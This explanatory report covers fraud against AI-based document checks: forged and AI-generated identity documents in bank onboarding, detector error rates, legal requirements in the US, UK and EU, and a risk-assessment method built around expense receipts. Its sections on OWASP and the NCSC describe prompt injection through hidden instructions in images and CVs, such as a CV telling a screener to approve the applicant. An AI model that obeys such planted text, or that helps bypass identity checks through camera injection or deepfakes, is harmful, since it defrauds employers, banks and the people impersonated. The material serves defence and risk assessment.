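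Retailers can check the goods in a similar way. When Boll & Branch asked the customer with the supposedly torn sheets to show the damage on a video call, the customer never replied. Bogg now requires customers with suspicious claims to return the product before it pays a refund. Its bags are large and expensive to ship, and its customer service manager worries that dishonest customers will make the process harder for honest ones.

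## Forged identity documents in remote customer checks

A bank has no earlier dealings with a new customer to check an application against. When the customer applies online, the bank usually starts with a photograph of a passport, identity card or driving licence and a picture of the customer's face. Banks call this process "know your customer", or KYC. Criminals want to pass it because an account in another name lets them receive and move stolen money.

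### From photograph to open account

A customer applying for a bank account on her phone may first have to photograph her identity card in the bank's app. The photo's quality limits every later test, because blur, glare and compression can erase fine details before any software examines them. A vision-language model can identify the type of document and check whether the photo is sharp enough.

Software then reads the customer's name, date of birth, document number and expiry date. Vision-language models suit this task, as they suit reading invoices, and can also catch careless forgeries whose fields contradict each other.

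The next step is to test whether the card is authentic. A model can compare its layout and lettering with genuine examples, but some security features can be detected only under special light, at certain angles or by touch. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, lists ultraviolet inks and raised elements among the features that require physical inspection.

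Many documents also contain a chip whose data software can verify cryptographically. A forger can print a new portrait on the card but cannot produce valid chip data to match it. But many remote checks do not read the chip. Das and colleagues also warn that criminals can relay signals from a genuine chip held elsewhere.

The bank then compares the portrait on the card with a selfie, usually using specialised face recognition software. In tests by the US Department of Homeland Security, 10 of 16 commercial systems met the minimum standards for this step and 5 met stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. A match shows only that both pictures appear to show the same person, so a forger who has put his own face on the card should pass this check.

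A liveness test checks whether a real person is in front of the camera. The app may ask the applicant to turn her head, or analyse motion, skin texture and depth. A vision-language model cannot reliably make this check from one still picture. It would need video or sensor data, and the bank would need to know that these came from the phone's own camera.

Finally, the bank can check the details against the issuer's database or another trusted record, since no model can tell from a photograph whether the authorities issued a licence number. But a check that confirms only names and numbers could miss fraud, because a criminal can combine a victim's real name and number with his own portrait. *Horizon Scan*, from FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, reports that criminals have opened bank accounts with "hybrid" identities that merge details of victims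 and suspects. The bank would need the portrait from the issuer's records or the document's chip to detect the swap.

### False documents and false images

In a presentation attack, the criminal shows a real camera something false, such as a printed card or a picture on a screen. In an injection attack, the criminal feeds a false image directly into the system, for example by uploading a file or using software that imitates a camera. The bank receives a digital picture in both cases, but different evidence can expose each attack.

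Photographing a screen often creates wavy interference patterns, and cheap printing leaves a visible pattern of dots. Many detectors look for these traces. An injected image may contain neither, because nobody printed or photographed it.

An app that accepts only pictures from the phone's camera makes injection harder but does not stop a good printed forgery. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *IDSPACE* that a forger can photograph a fake card with a real phone and the official app. The photo's metadata will then be genuine even though the card is fake.

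Criminals also combine face-swapping tools with stolen or AI-generated documents and feed the result through a false camera, according to the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026). The report reviews 17 face-swapping tools and finds that most are imperfect, but some can already impersonate a person convincingly in live video. Asking applicants to turn their heads may therefore not stop this kind of fraud.

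### What image generators get wrong

*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, January 2026) examined whether publicly available image generators, including Stable Diffusion, Flux-2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, could produce documents that would withstand expert inspection. All the models were used without extra training.

The models produced garbled text and cards that looked too clean when they generated a document from a written description, and several added bears to Californian driving licences. The results were better when Vinogradov supplied a clean template and asked ten models to place it on a table or in someone's hand. The models kept the general layout but smoothed out security patterns, distorted letters and sometimes made the card the wrong size.

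When the models replaced the portrait, they also failed to reproduce the distinct textures that laser engraving and inkjet printing leave on genuine documents. Their imitation of engraving looked like a grey digital photograph, and their imitation of inkjet had a regular grain instead of irregular dots. They altered parts of the card that they were supposed to leave alone, making tiny text unreadable and flattening background patterns.

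Vinogradov concludes that generators imitate the general appearance of a document but not the material features that experts examine. The study relies on one person's judgement of selected examples and did not test any forgery in a real identity check, so it gives no pass rates. Newer generators may do better. Vinogradov acknowledges that a criminal could also hide some flaws with ordinary editing software or a blurry photograph.

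The models also render some scripts much worse than others. In 200 attempts to replace text on identity documents, Das and colleagues got correctly formed characters in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. Malformed characters help a checker spot forgeries because they remain visible in an ordinary photograph, but they will become less common as generators improve.

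### Incidents reported by regulators

US banks have accepted identity documents that they later suspected were made with AI. In an alert to banks, FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, said that suspicious activity reports describing such documents had increased since 2023. Criminals had altered or generated images of driving licences and passports, used them to open accounts, and laundered money from other frauds through those accounts.

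Banks often discovered the forgeries only when they reviewed the account-opening documents again, in some cases after suspicious activity on the account. FinCEN gives no totals, and the banks only suspected that AI was involved.

In September 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, described incidents elsewhere in Asia. Levin's *Three Deepfake Threats Financial Institutions Can't Ignore from Singapore's MAS* summarises them for Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection. In August 2024, an Indonesian lender found that fraudsters had used a virtual camera to pass off AI-generated photographs as live pictures in loan applications. Crowe's *Deepfakes and the Changing Risk Landscape for Finance Institutions* (2025) gives the same account.

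In Vietnam and Thailand, malware stole photographs, videos and banking credentials from victims' phones. Attackers used the photographs and videos to make deepfakes that passed face checks at several banks. In August 2023, institutions in Hong Kong approved $25,000 in fraudulent loans after receiving images doctored with AI.

The Indonesian, Vietnamese and Thai attacks succeeded by deceiving the face check. As Levin describes them, none required a convincing imitation of a hologram or an engraved portrait, so they do not contradict Vinogradov's findings. FinCEN's reports are more relevant to those findings because the false documents themselves passed the checks.

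OnlyFake, a well-known underground website, sold pictures of forged passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Das and colleagues report that its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 of these pictures, which they describe as AI-generated. The site advertised "neural networks", but Vinogradov suspects that it mainly filled in templates with ordinary image editing and used AI for details such as portraits. If so, some of the fraud that people attribute to AI depends more on good templates than on AI.

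### Why a rough imitation can be enough

A forged document that an expert would detect can still pass a bank's check if the bank does not examine the features that reveal the forgery. Vinogradov concludes from the incidents that some verification services still rely mainly on a document's general appearance.

Low image resolution can hide signs of forgery. If a standard card, 85.6 millimetres wide, spans 1,000 pixels in a photograph, security text a quarter of a millimetre high would be only about three pixels high. That is well below the 8 to 10 pixels that models needed in Cisco's tests, so a vision-language model could not tell real microtext from a blurred imitation. A single photograph also cannot show whether a hologram changes as the card moves.

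Some genuine documents have few security features to inspect. Das and colleagues note that a forger can print an altered design on a blank plastic card, and that the result may look plausible if the real document has no hologram or special ink.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) recommends that institutions examine holograms, tiny print and colour-changing inks. Vinogradov's description of this guidance gives the example of asking the customer for a short video of the document being tilted. Other safeguards include requiring high-resolution pictures and comparing the details with trusted records. A tilt test should expose a flat printed copy, but it is less useful against an attacker who can inject a generated video. Linklaters' *Singapore* reports that MAS therefore also wants institutions to protect the customer's device or app against injection.

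FinCEN recommends live checks by audio or video, and warns that criminals may try to avoid them by claiming repeated technical problems or asking to switch to another means of communication. Honest customers have technical problems too, so this behaviour justifies a closer check but not a refusal. Software can also flag webcam plugins that play recorded video, and a reverse image search may find the applicant's portrait in an online gallery of AI-generated faces.

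### Detectors on unfamiliar documents

Das and colleagues tested four vision-language models and five specialised detectors on documents that were not in the detectors' training data. They took document layouts from public references, replaced the text and portraits with generative editing tools, and printed 140 fake cards on plastic. They photographed the cards with four devices, producing 560 images, and compared these with 136 images of genuine documents.

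The table shows the results in per cent. The last column gives the share of genuine documents that each detector would reject if it were set to let through only 1% of forgeries.

| Detector | Type | Forgeries passed | Genuine rejected | Genuine rejected, strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Vision-language | 37.14 | 5.88 | 78.24 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Vision-language | 37.14 | 0.00 | 93.53 |
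| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Vision-language | 24.29 | 17.65 | 73.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Vision-language | 30.71 | 2.94 | 100.00 |
| DINOv2 | Specialised | 27.14 | 38.24 | 97.06 |
| AS-DPAD | Specialised | 27.86 | 32.35 | 79.41 |
| EdgeDoc | Specialised | 30.71 | 76.47 | 97.79 |
| Sunlight | Specialised | 25.00 | 61.76 | 94.12 |
| Two-Branch | Specialised | 32.14 | 82.35 | 100.00 |

At their normal settings, all nine systems missed roughly a quarter to over a third of the forgeries. The vision-language models accepted most genuine documents, while the specialised detectors rejected many of them. EdgeDoc and Two-Branch accepted a larger share of forgeries than of genuine documents. At the strict setting, even the best detector would turn away almost three-quarters of honest customers, so no bank could use it.

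According to the paper's abstract, even the strongest models have miss rates above 25%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's was slightly below that. The two GPT-5 models have the same miss rate and the same average score on forgeries, so one row may contain a copying error. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 are no longer the newest models.

The task was difficult for the specialised detectors because none had been trained on AI-edited designs printed on plastic. Three had been trained on printed copies and pictures of screens, while EdgeDoc and Sunlight came from a competition on digitally altered images. Poor performance on a new kind of forgery is still a serious weakness, because a bank cannot choose which kinds it receives.

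The US Department of Homeland Security tested seven commercial document checkers in 2025, using genuine identity documents from Maryland and California and fraudulent ones from an investigators' laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five accepted too many forgeries to meet the minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine documents.

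One product rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of forgeries, so it was more likely to accept a forgery than a genuine document. The best product met the department's stricter goal for forgeries and its minimum standard for genuine documents. Biometric Update does not report whether any of the products used vision-language models or how many of the forgeries involved AI.

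Training on the right documents can greatly improve forgery detection. Das and colleagues describe how other researchers trained SmolVLM2, a small vision-language model, on identity cards from Chile and Mexico. Those researchers measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a detector misses forgeries and rejects genuine documents equally often. It was 0.93% for Chilean cards and 5.99% for Mexican ones, compared with more than 45% for models without this training. Results on synthetic passports from Poland, Portugal and Spain were unstable, so a bank with customers in many countries could not rely on good results from only two countries.

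In another experiment, a specialised detector needed documents from only 50 people in a new country to reach an average equal error rate of 3.10%. The test covered printed copies and pictures of screens, but not injected images.

Small digital edits, such as a changed date of birth, are harder to detect. In a 2025 competition with 26 teams, every entry performed close to chance on carefully blended changes to small text fields, with a Matthews correlation coefficient near zero.

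As with receipts, comparing many documents can reveal fraud that isn't visible in a single document. Researchers grouped 20,448 Canadian identity documents by visual similarity and found 276 cases of physical forgery, 222 of which existing detectors had missed. This method catches forgers who reuse the same production process, but it would probably miss a single careful forgery.

### Why test documents are scarce

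Developers need many genuine documents to train and test a detector, but privacy law restricts how they can collect and share them. Das and colleagues reviewed nine public collections or families of collections. Only one contained material from real identity documents, and it consisted of anonymised fragments of Spanish documents from 30 people. The others used mock-ups or synthetic designs, which lack many of the features that experts examine.

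Recruiting volunteers is possible but expensive. Xie and colleagues cite a US government study that recruited 3,991 people to photograph their documents and faces for a test of commercial identity checks. The organisers still could not fully control the quality of the pictures or recruit equal numbers from every group.

In September 2026, Xie and colleagues published IDSPACE, a program that generates synthetic test documents from a few examples. They used it to create 359,240 images of ten types of European identity document. Half are flat digital designs, almost all the rest are simulated scans, and 500 are simulated phone pictures.

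A synthetic document is useful for testing only if a detector treats it like the original. IDSPACE therefore adjusts details such as fonts, colours and noise to increase both visual similarity and "prediction consistency":

consistency = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ) = f(x̃ᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is an original document, x̃ᵢ is its synthetic counterpart, f is the detector's verdict, and m is the number of pairs. The bracket is 1 when the two verdicts agree and 0 otherwise.

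The researchers measured this with five specialised image classifiers, not vision-language models. The verdicts agreed 65% of the time on average with their earlier generator, and IDSPACE raised that average to between 81% and 96%, depending on which classifiers guided the adjustments. With only two original examples, one classifier's verdicts agreed 81% of the time using IDSPACE and 41% using the earlier generator.

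However, a detector that misses the same forgery in both versions counts as consistent, so consistent results can still be wrong. The supposedly real documents in this test also came from MIDV and SIDTD, two of the collections that Das and colleagues classify as mock-ups or synthetic. The results therefore show that IDSPACE can replace these collections, without establishing whether it can replace passports in circulation.

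Four specialised classifiers trained on IDSPACE images were 95% to almost 100% accurate on mock-ups where someone had copied a field from one document to another. These results are not directly comparable with those of Das and colleagues, who tested a different kind of forgery, but a bank should not expect such high accuracy on unfamiliar documents.

Xie and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to distinguish their synthetic documents from the originals. It was right 47% of the time without examples and at most 59% with them, when guessing would give about 50%. The test shows that an older general model could not recognise these synthetic images, but does not measure how well the model would detect an altered name or portrait.

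To measure how often a forgery detector rejects genuine documents, a bank can run it on documents from customers already verified by other means. Measuring how often the detector misses forgeries is harder, because the bank knows only about the forgeries that somebody eventually caught.

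## What standards and laws require

Banks and employers have plenty of official advice on how well their systems should resist manipulation, but few legal duties. American and British guidance covers deliberate attacks in detail but is voluntary. EU law is binding, but its most direct requirement on manipulated inputs does not apply until December 2027 and does not cover most of the uses described so far.

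### NIST's taxonomy and risk framework

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. For example, a dishonest supplier might use an invoice to get a deployed generative model to output a wrong account number. The supplier would control one uploaded file and know nothing about the model's parameters.

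The taxonomy's main division is between attacks on predictive AI and attacks on generative AI, but both kinds are relevant to vision-language models. It lists altered pixels under predictive AI, which includes image classifiers, and instructions planted in documents under generative AI. A company that uses a generative model to label pictures needs to consider both. The taxonomy has no entry for forged receipts or passports, presumably because a forgery can succeed without exploiting any weakness in the model.

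Vassilev and colleagues warn that combining images with text does not necessarily make a model more robust. Attackers can alter both at once, as Ren and colleagues did with pictures and captions, so a defence that considers only one is unlikely to stop them. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that people who propose a defence also try to break it, but acknowledge that tests can underestimate attackers with more time or luck. They do not say how much risk an organisation should accept.

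Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2023, an organisation should decide who is responsible for AI risks, identify what a system is for and whom it could harm, measure those risks, and act on the results. The measurements include security and resilience as well as accuracy. A 2024 companion document on generative AI also suggests red-teaming for prompt injection and adversarial examples.

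All of this is voluntary. A company also cannot escape liability just by showing that it followed NIST's taxonomy.

### OWASP on instructions in images

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software risks. In August, OWASP (2026) published a new list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection ranked first, as it had in both earlier editions.

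OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* warned that attackers could hide instructions in an image that accompanies harmless text. The 2026 edition expands the entry to cover attacks that work across input types, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by the security company Invicti. Invicti calls instructions in images, audio and video a mostly undefended route. This is plausible for images, because much of the protection that page images gave in earlier experiments seems to be a side effect of how developers train models.

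For the first time, OWASP also compared its members' votes with real incidents. It collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Based on incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that security teams fight prompt injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Another likely reason is that such databases mainly record flaws in software products. An employer that finds a hidden list of skills in a CV has little reason to report it there, so the low count is weak evidence of how often recruitment or expense systems are attacked.

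OWASP, whose guidance has no legal force, advises developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go.

### The National Cyber Security Centre on prompt injection

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, an NCSC technical director, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate. Language models don't separate the two, so there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

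In the post, David C gives the example of a CV with a hidden instruction to approve the applicant for interview. Filters that look for known phrases are a weak defence because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction. David C recommends using ordinary software to restrict what the system can do, and keeping enough records to notice failed attempts. He also warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

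The post also endorses the rule that while a model processes material from someone, it should have only the permissions that person would have. This works well for an agent that reads emails from strangers. It is harder to apply to recruitment, because no employer would let applicants rate themselves, but the model is used specifically to rate them.

The post's argument also applies to images, which it does not discuss, because a vision-language model processes image embeddings and instructions as one sequence. Both the advice and the European technical specification it draws on, ETSI TS 104 223, are voluntary.

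### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. "Robustness" here mainly means coping with errors and faults, while attacks come under cybersecurity. A system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, output or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, its protections must address inputs designed to make the model err, including adversarial examples.

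Altered pixels clearly fall within this wording. The article does not mention prompt injection, but hidden instructions very probably fall within it too, because an employer who invites people to upload CVs does not authorise them to change how the system judges those CVs. An invented degree in plain view probably falls outside the wording, since the lie exploits no technical weakness. A hidden list of skills is less clear, but it works only because the system reads text that a recruiter cannot see, which is arguably a technical weakness.

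The Act does not prescribe an attack test or a maximum attack success rate, but providers must test high-risk systems before release. They must also tell customers what level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity the system was tested for and what level to expect. A provider that had tested only CVs from honest applicants would struggle to meet this duty. Providers of recruitment systems assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to examine their attack tests before the product goes on sale.

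The "provider" is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. An employer that buys a screening product is a "deployer". It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. But an employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a CV screener can become a provider itself, with all the duties under Article 15.

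The EU AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only for the most powerful general-purpose models. This requirement has applied since August 2025 and concerns large-scale risks to society, so it would not oblige a developer to test whether its model could misread an altered receipt.

### When Article 15 applies

As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply to anyone. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

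A supplier that puts a CV screening system on the EU market before December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

It is unclear whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change. If it does, suppliers have a reason to keep old models even when newer ones resist attacks better. If it does not, they could replace the component that matters most for security and remain exempt.

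### Which uses are high-risk

The July regulation did not change Annex III. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the annex's headings, which include biometrics, employment, access to essential services, and the administration of justice. The entries under these headings are narrower than the headings suggest.

| Use | What Annex III provides | Will Article 15 apply? |
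|---|---|---|
| Screening job applications | Includes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates | Yes, with narrow exceptions |
| Helping a judge assess court filings | Includes systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law | Yes, with narrow exceptions |
| Matching a selfie to an identity document | Excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be | No |
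| Detecting financial fraud | Excludes fraud detection from the entry on credit scoring | Usually no |
| Checking expense claims | Includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour | Possibly |
| Reading supplier invoices | No entry | No |
| Moderating posts and adverts | No entry | No |

Recruitment is the clearest case, but the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. A tool that copies names and dates from CVs into a form might qualify, but one that scores applicants would not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people.

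The exclusion for identity verification covers a bank that compares an applicant's selfie with the portrait on her passport. If the bank also searches for her face among images of known fraudsters, confirming her identity is no longer the system's only purpose, and the bank would need to check whether the entry on remote biometric identification applies. Judging whether the passport is genuine does not require biometrics, and Annex III has no entry for banks that do this.

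The exception for financial fraud is also limited, because it belongs to the entry on creditworthiness. It does not automatically exempt a fraud detector that falls under another entry, such as the one on monitoring workers' behaviour. Software that reads a receipt and checks the total is unlikely to count as such monitoring, but software that compares an employee's claims over several months and flags likely fraud comes much closer.

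### What the Digital Services Act requires of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, another binding law, already applies to platform moderation. Online services, except those run by small businesses, must report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible error rate. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. Facebook and Instagram are in this group.

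These figures need not include deliberate attacks. A platform could measure errors on an ordinary sample of posts and report a low rate, even if altered pictures could easily fool its model.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post, shows it to fewer people or suspends an account must normally give the user specific reasons. These include the rule or law it relied on and whether it used automation to find the post or make the decision. The Act exempts high-volume deceptive commercial content, so platforms don't have to help spammers improve their next attempt, but a person who alters a single banned picture and tries again would still receive reasons.

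Platforms must give users at least six months to complain and cannot decide complaints solely by automated means. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, though the Act does not specify how closely they must examine each case. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it online, so the process can correct missed violations as well as wrongful removals. Small platforms are exempt from these requirements.

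The Act's rules on systemic risk come closest to requiring attack tests. Very large platforms must assess at least once a year how their services could spread illegal content or cause other serious harms, including through intentional manipulation. They must then take reasonable measures to reduce those risks, which can include testing their algorithms. They must also pay for an independent audit. But a platform could satisfy much of this by studying fake accounts and bot networks, without testing whether altered pixels fool its moderation model.

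Under the July regulation, the European Commission will also supervise AI Act compliance for AI systems built into very large platforms. It will start with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. The regulation gives the Commission more power to investigate, but it does not make moderation a high-risk use, so Article 15 of the AI Act still won't apply.

### Uses without a specific rule

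Neither EU law requires a company to test an invoice reader, a refund system or a motor insurer's photograph checker against manipulation. They also do not require it for most expense checks or for the document checks that banks use for new customers. More general EU laws still apply. Data protection law requires suitable security for personal data, and DORA, the financial resilience law, requires banks to test important computer systems. These two laws do not limit how many forged passports a document checker may accept.

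The gap matters less for invoices, because a company that pays a forged one usually loses its own money and therefore has a reason to test its system. A bank that accepts a forged identity card may harm someone who never dealt with the bank, such as the person whose name is on the account or the victim whose stolen money passes through it. Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to verify their customers, but a bank could use a vision-language model to do so even if no one has measured how easily a forger can get a fake document past the model.

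The AI Act helps companies that check receipts and photographs by requiring the makers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as AI-generated. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. A missing mark will still be weak evidence that a receipt is genuine.

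## How to assess the risk of a deployment

The risk of using a vision-language model depends on who sends the files, what they gain from a wrong answer, and what happens after the model gives one. The table compares the main cases. "Laboratory" means that researchers staged the attack, and "real use" means that people tried it for their own purposes.

| Case | Who supplies the file | What the attacker gains | Likely manipulation | What the output triggers | Who is harmed | Evidence |
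|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned post or advert | The poster or advertiser | An audience or sales | Simple edits, camouflaged words, altered pixels | The post stays online | Viewers and people the post targets | Repeated posting in real use; altered images mostly in the laboratory |
| Harmless picture made to look unsafe | An honest user who found it online | Disruption of a rival or a person | Altered pixels | A refused request or a penalty | The user and the service | Laboratory |
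| Supplier invoice | A supplier or an impostor | A payment | Forgery, written instructions | A bank transfer | The customer | Forgery in real use; instructions in the laboratory |
| Job application | The applicant | An interview | Hidden text, usually skills | A rating or rank | Other applicants and the employer | Frequency from real use; effect from the laboratory |
| Research paper or court filing | The author or litigant | A good review or ruling | Hidden instructions | Advice to a reviewer or judge | Readers or the other side | Attempts in real use; effect from the laboratory |
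| Expense receipt | The employee | A reimbursement | Forgery | A payment to the employee | The employer | Real use |
| Photograph of damage | The customer | A refund or insurance payout | Forgery | A refund or payout | The retailer or insurer | Real use, with few reliable counts |
| Identity document | The applicant | An account in another name | Forgery, injected images | A new account | The bank, the impersonated person and fraud victims | Incidents in real use; error rates from the laboratory |
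| Image that an agent opens | A stranger | Data or access | Written instructions | An email, a command or new code | The agent's user | Researchers' attacks on real products |
| Medical image | The hospital | Usually nothing | False labels and pen marks | A suggested diagnosis | The patient | Laboratory |

In most of these cases, the person who gains from a wrong answer also controls the file. Medical images are an exception, because a pathologist's notes can mislead a model by accident. An assessment therefore has to cover honest mistakes as well as fraud.

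People who cheat deployed systems mostly choose simple methods, such as white text or a free image generator. Dagens PS's *Arméchef förfalskade kvitton för 83 000 kronor* cites a Financial Times report that the payments company Ramp flagged over $1 million in fraudulent invoices in the first 90 days of using a new AI tool. The evidence on adversarial perturbations still comes from experiments. Perhaps few people use them in practice, or companies don't notice when they work. It makes sense to assess the simple methods first and add adversarial perturbations where a single success would do serious harm.

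### What a failed attempt costs the sender

A user whose banned picture fails review can often try again, and only one version has to get through. An employee who submits fake receipts, however, risks being caught with each one. If a detector catches 59% of fakes and its results are independent, three fakes have about a 7% chance of all getting through.

A detector's results on successive fakes may not be independent, because a detector that misses one receipt from an image generator may well miss the next. An employer that catches a fake receipt gets the full benefit only if it then checks the same person's earlier claims. A bank can do less about a rejected applicant, who may apply to another bank. An assessment should therefore record what happens after a failed attempt, including whether the sender can try again immediately.

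### List the senders and their motives

Suppose an employer wants a vision-language model to read expense claims and approve the small ones. Employees will send their own files and forward others from hotels, airlines and restaurants. If the system accepts documents by email, strangers may be able to send files too.

Each sender may have several motives. An employee might invent a meal, inflate a real bill, claim for a private trip or replace a lost receipt, and these call for different checks. Dagens PS describes a former manager in the Norwegian army who admitted fraud. He had removed his relatives' names from flight and accommodation documents, which made a family holiday in Orlando look like a business trip he had taken alone. He received about 82,000 Norwegian kroner, and a colleague discovered the fraud by chance.

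Many of those payments were real, so comparing the totals with card records might not have exposed him. To catch him, the employer needed the airline's passenger list or the landlord's booking record. An assessment that listed only invented purchases would have led the employer to choose the wrong check.

### Trace every conversion of the file

A receipt can change several times between the employee's phone and the model. The phone compresses the photograph, the expense app may shrink it, and other software may extract its text. The forgery detector, the vision-language model and the human reviewer may each receive a different version. The employer should save a copy of a few test receipts after each step and compare the copies.

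Compression alone can cause false alarms. *DocQT* (2026) found that detectors of altered areas in documents performed worse when a file's JPEG compression settings differed from those in their training data. The best score was 0.900 out of 1 on a test collection with uniform settings, but 0.418 and 0.259 on two collections made with other software or file formats. Training one detector on compression settings from real use cut the share of genuine pixels it wrongly flagged to less than a sixth.

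A file's appearance is weak evidence of how it was made. According to Treasury News Network, some employees add forged scanning watermarks to fake receipts to make the receipts look like scans of paper.

The employer should also find out what happens when a check fails to finish. In the hireEZ résumé study, Zhang and colleagues could compare their two detectors on only 62,029 of 83,277 résumés, mainly because the page comparison ran out of time on long or complicated files. If a system approved every file it could not check, an applicant could evade the check by submitting a very long one. Unchecked files should go to a person or back to the sender.

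### Decide what the model may do

The employer should list every action that the model's answer can trigger without a person's approval. In this example, the system might pay a claim, reject it, ask for more evidence or report the employee to a manager. Paying a $30 claim by mistake costs little, but wrongly reporting someone for fraud could damage their career. The system could therefore pay small claims automatically and leave accusations to people.

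The employer needs a monthly limit per person as well as a limit on each claim. With only a $50 limit on automatic approvals, the employee who submitted 45 receipts averaging just under that amount could have collected more than $2,000. Ordinary software should enforce both limits so that text in a receipt cannot change them.

### Set acceptable rates for both errors

Before seeing a supplier's results, the employer should decide how many errors it can accept. Otherwise, it may adopt whatever rates the product achieves. One limit is the time staff have to review flagged receipts. Suppose they can review 200 for every 10,000 submitted, and 59 of those flagged are fake. The system can then wrongly flag at most 141 genuine receipts, or about 1.4%.

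The acceptable rate of missed fakes depends on how much harm each one causes and who suffers it. A bank's own losses understate the harm, because a criminal's account also harms people outside the bank.

A test also needs enough files to show whether the system meets these rates. A system that raises no false alarms on 100 genuine receipts could still raise roughly 300 in 10,000.

### Test the whole system against each aim

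Testers should try to get what a dishonest sender would want, such as payment for an invented meal or a higher total on a real bill. They should send the files through the normal app and count an attack as successful if the wrong payment would go out. They should also record whether the model itself gave a wrong answer. If a later check stops every bad payment, the system is safe for now, but the employer will know from these records how much that safety depends on the check.

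The text that a test tries to insert into a model's answer can change the result. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read page images, Liu and colleagues got it to add an ordinary phrase to its answer in about 26% of cases and a random string of the same length in 51%. An account number looks more like the random string, so a test that used only ordinary phrases might underestimate the risk to payments.

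Testers should make as many attempts as a real sender could. An employee who files one claim a week has about 50 chances a year, so testers should report the success rate for a series of that length as well as for the first attempt. At least some of the testers should know how the defences work.

Every test should also include honest files, since a defence can stop attacks by making the model worse at its job. They should cover faded receipts, foreign languages and multi-page bills. If a new defence stops ten fake claims but makes the model misread 200 real totals, the employer may be worse off.

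### An example with 10,000 receipts

Suppose employees submit 10,000 receipts, of which 1% are AI-generated. The best result Fu and colleagues reported in their matched comparison was for a detector that caught 59.41% of fake documents while passing 95% of real ones. At those rates, a detector would flag about 59 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine receipts, so only about 11% of its flags would be correct.

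The AppZen figures reported by PYMNTS work out to about $101 per fake receipt. If staff confirm every fake the detector flags, the employer avoids paying about $6,000. At an assumed $10 per review, the reviews cost about $5,500. The employer gains less than $500 and still pays about $4,100 for the 41 fakes the detector missed.

The general formula is:

net saving = N × [ p × r × (L − c) − (1 − p) × f × c ]

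The net benefit of using a detector to screen receipts for fakes is Npr(L − c) − N(1 − p)fc. N is the number of receipts, p is the share that are fake, r is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine receipts that it flags. L is the loss from each fake, and c is the cost of reviewing a flagged receipt. The first term is the gain from catching fakes, minus the cost of reviewing them, and the second is the cost of reviewing genuine receipts.

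The table shows how the result changes with the share of receipts that are fake. Dollar amounts are rounded to the nearest $10.

| Share that are fake | Fakes flagged | Genuine receipts flagged | Flags that are right | Fraud stopped | Cost of reviews | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 500 | 1.2% | $600 | $5,050 | −$4,450 |
| 0.5% | 30 | 498 | 5.6% | $3,000 | $5,270 | −$2,270 |
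| 1% | 59 | 495 | 10.7% | $6,000 | $5,540 | $460 |
| 5% | 297 | 475 | 38.5% | $30,000 | $7,720 | $22,280 |

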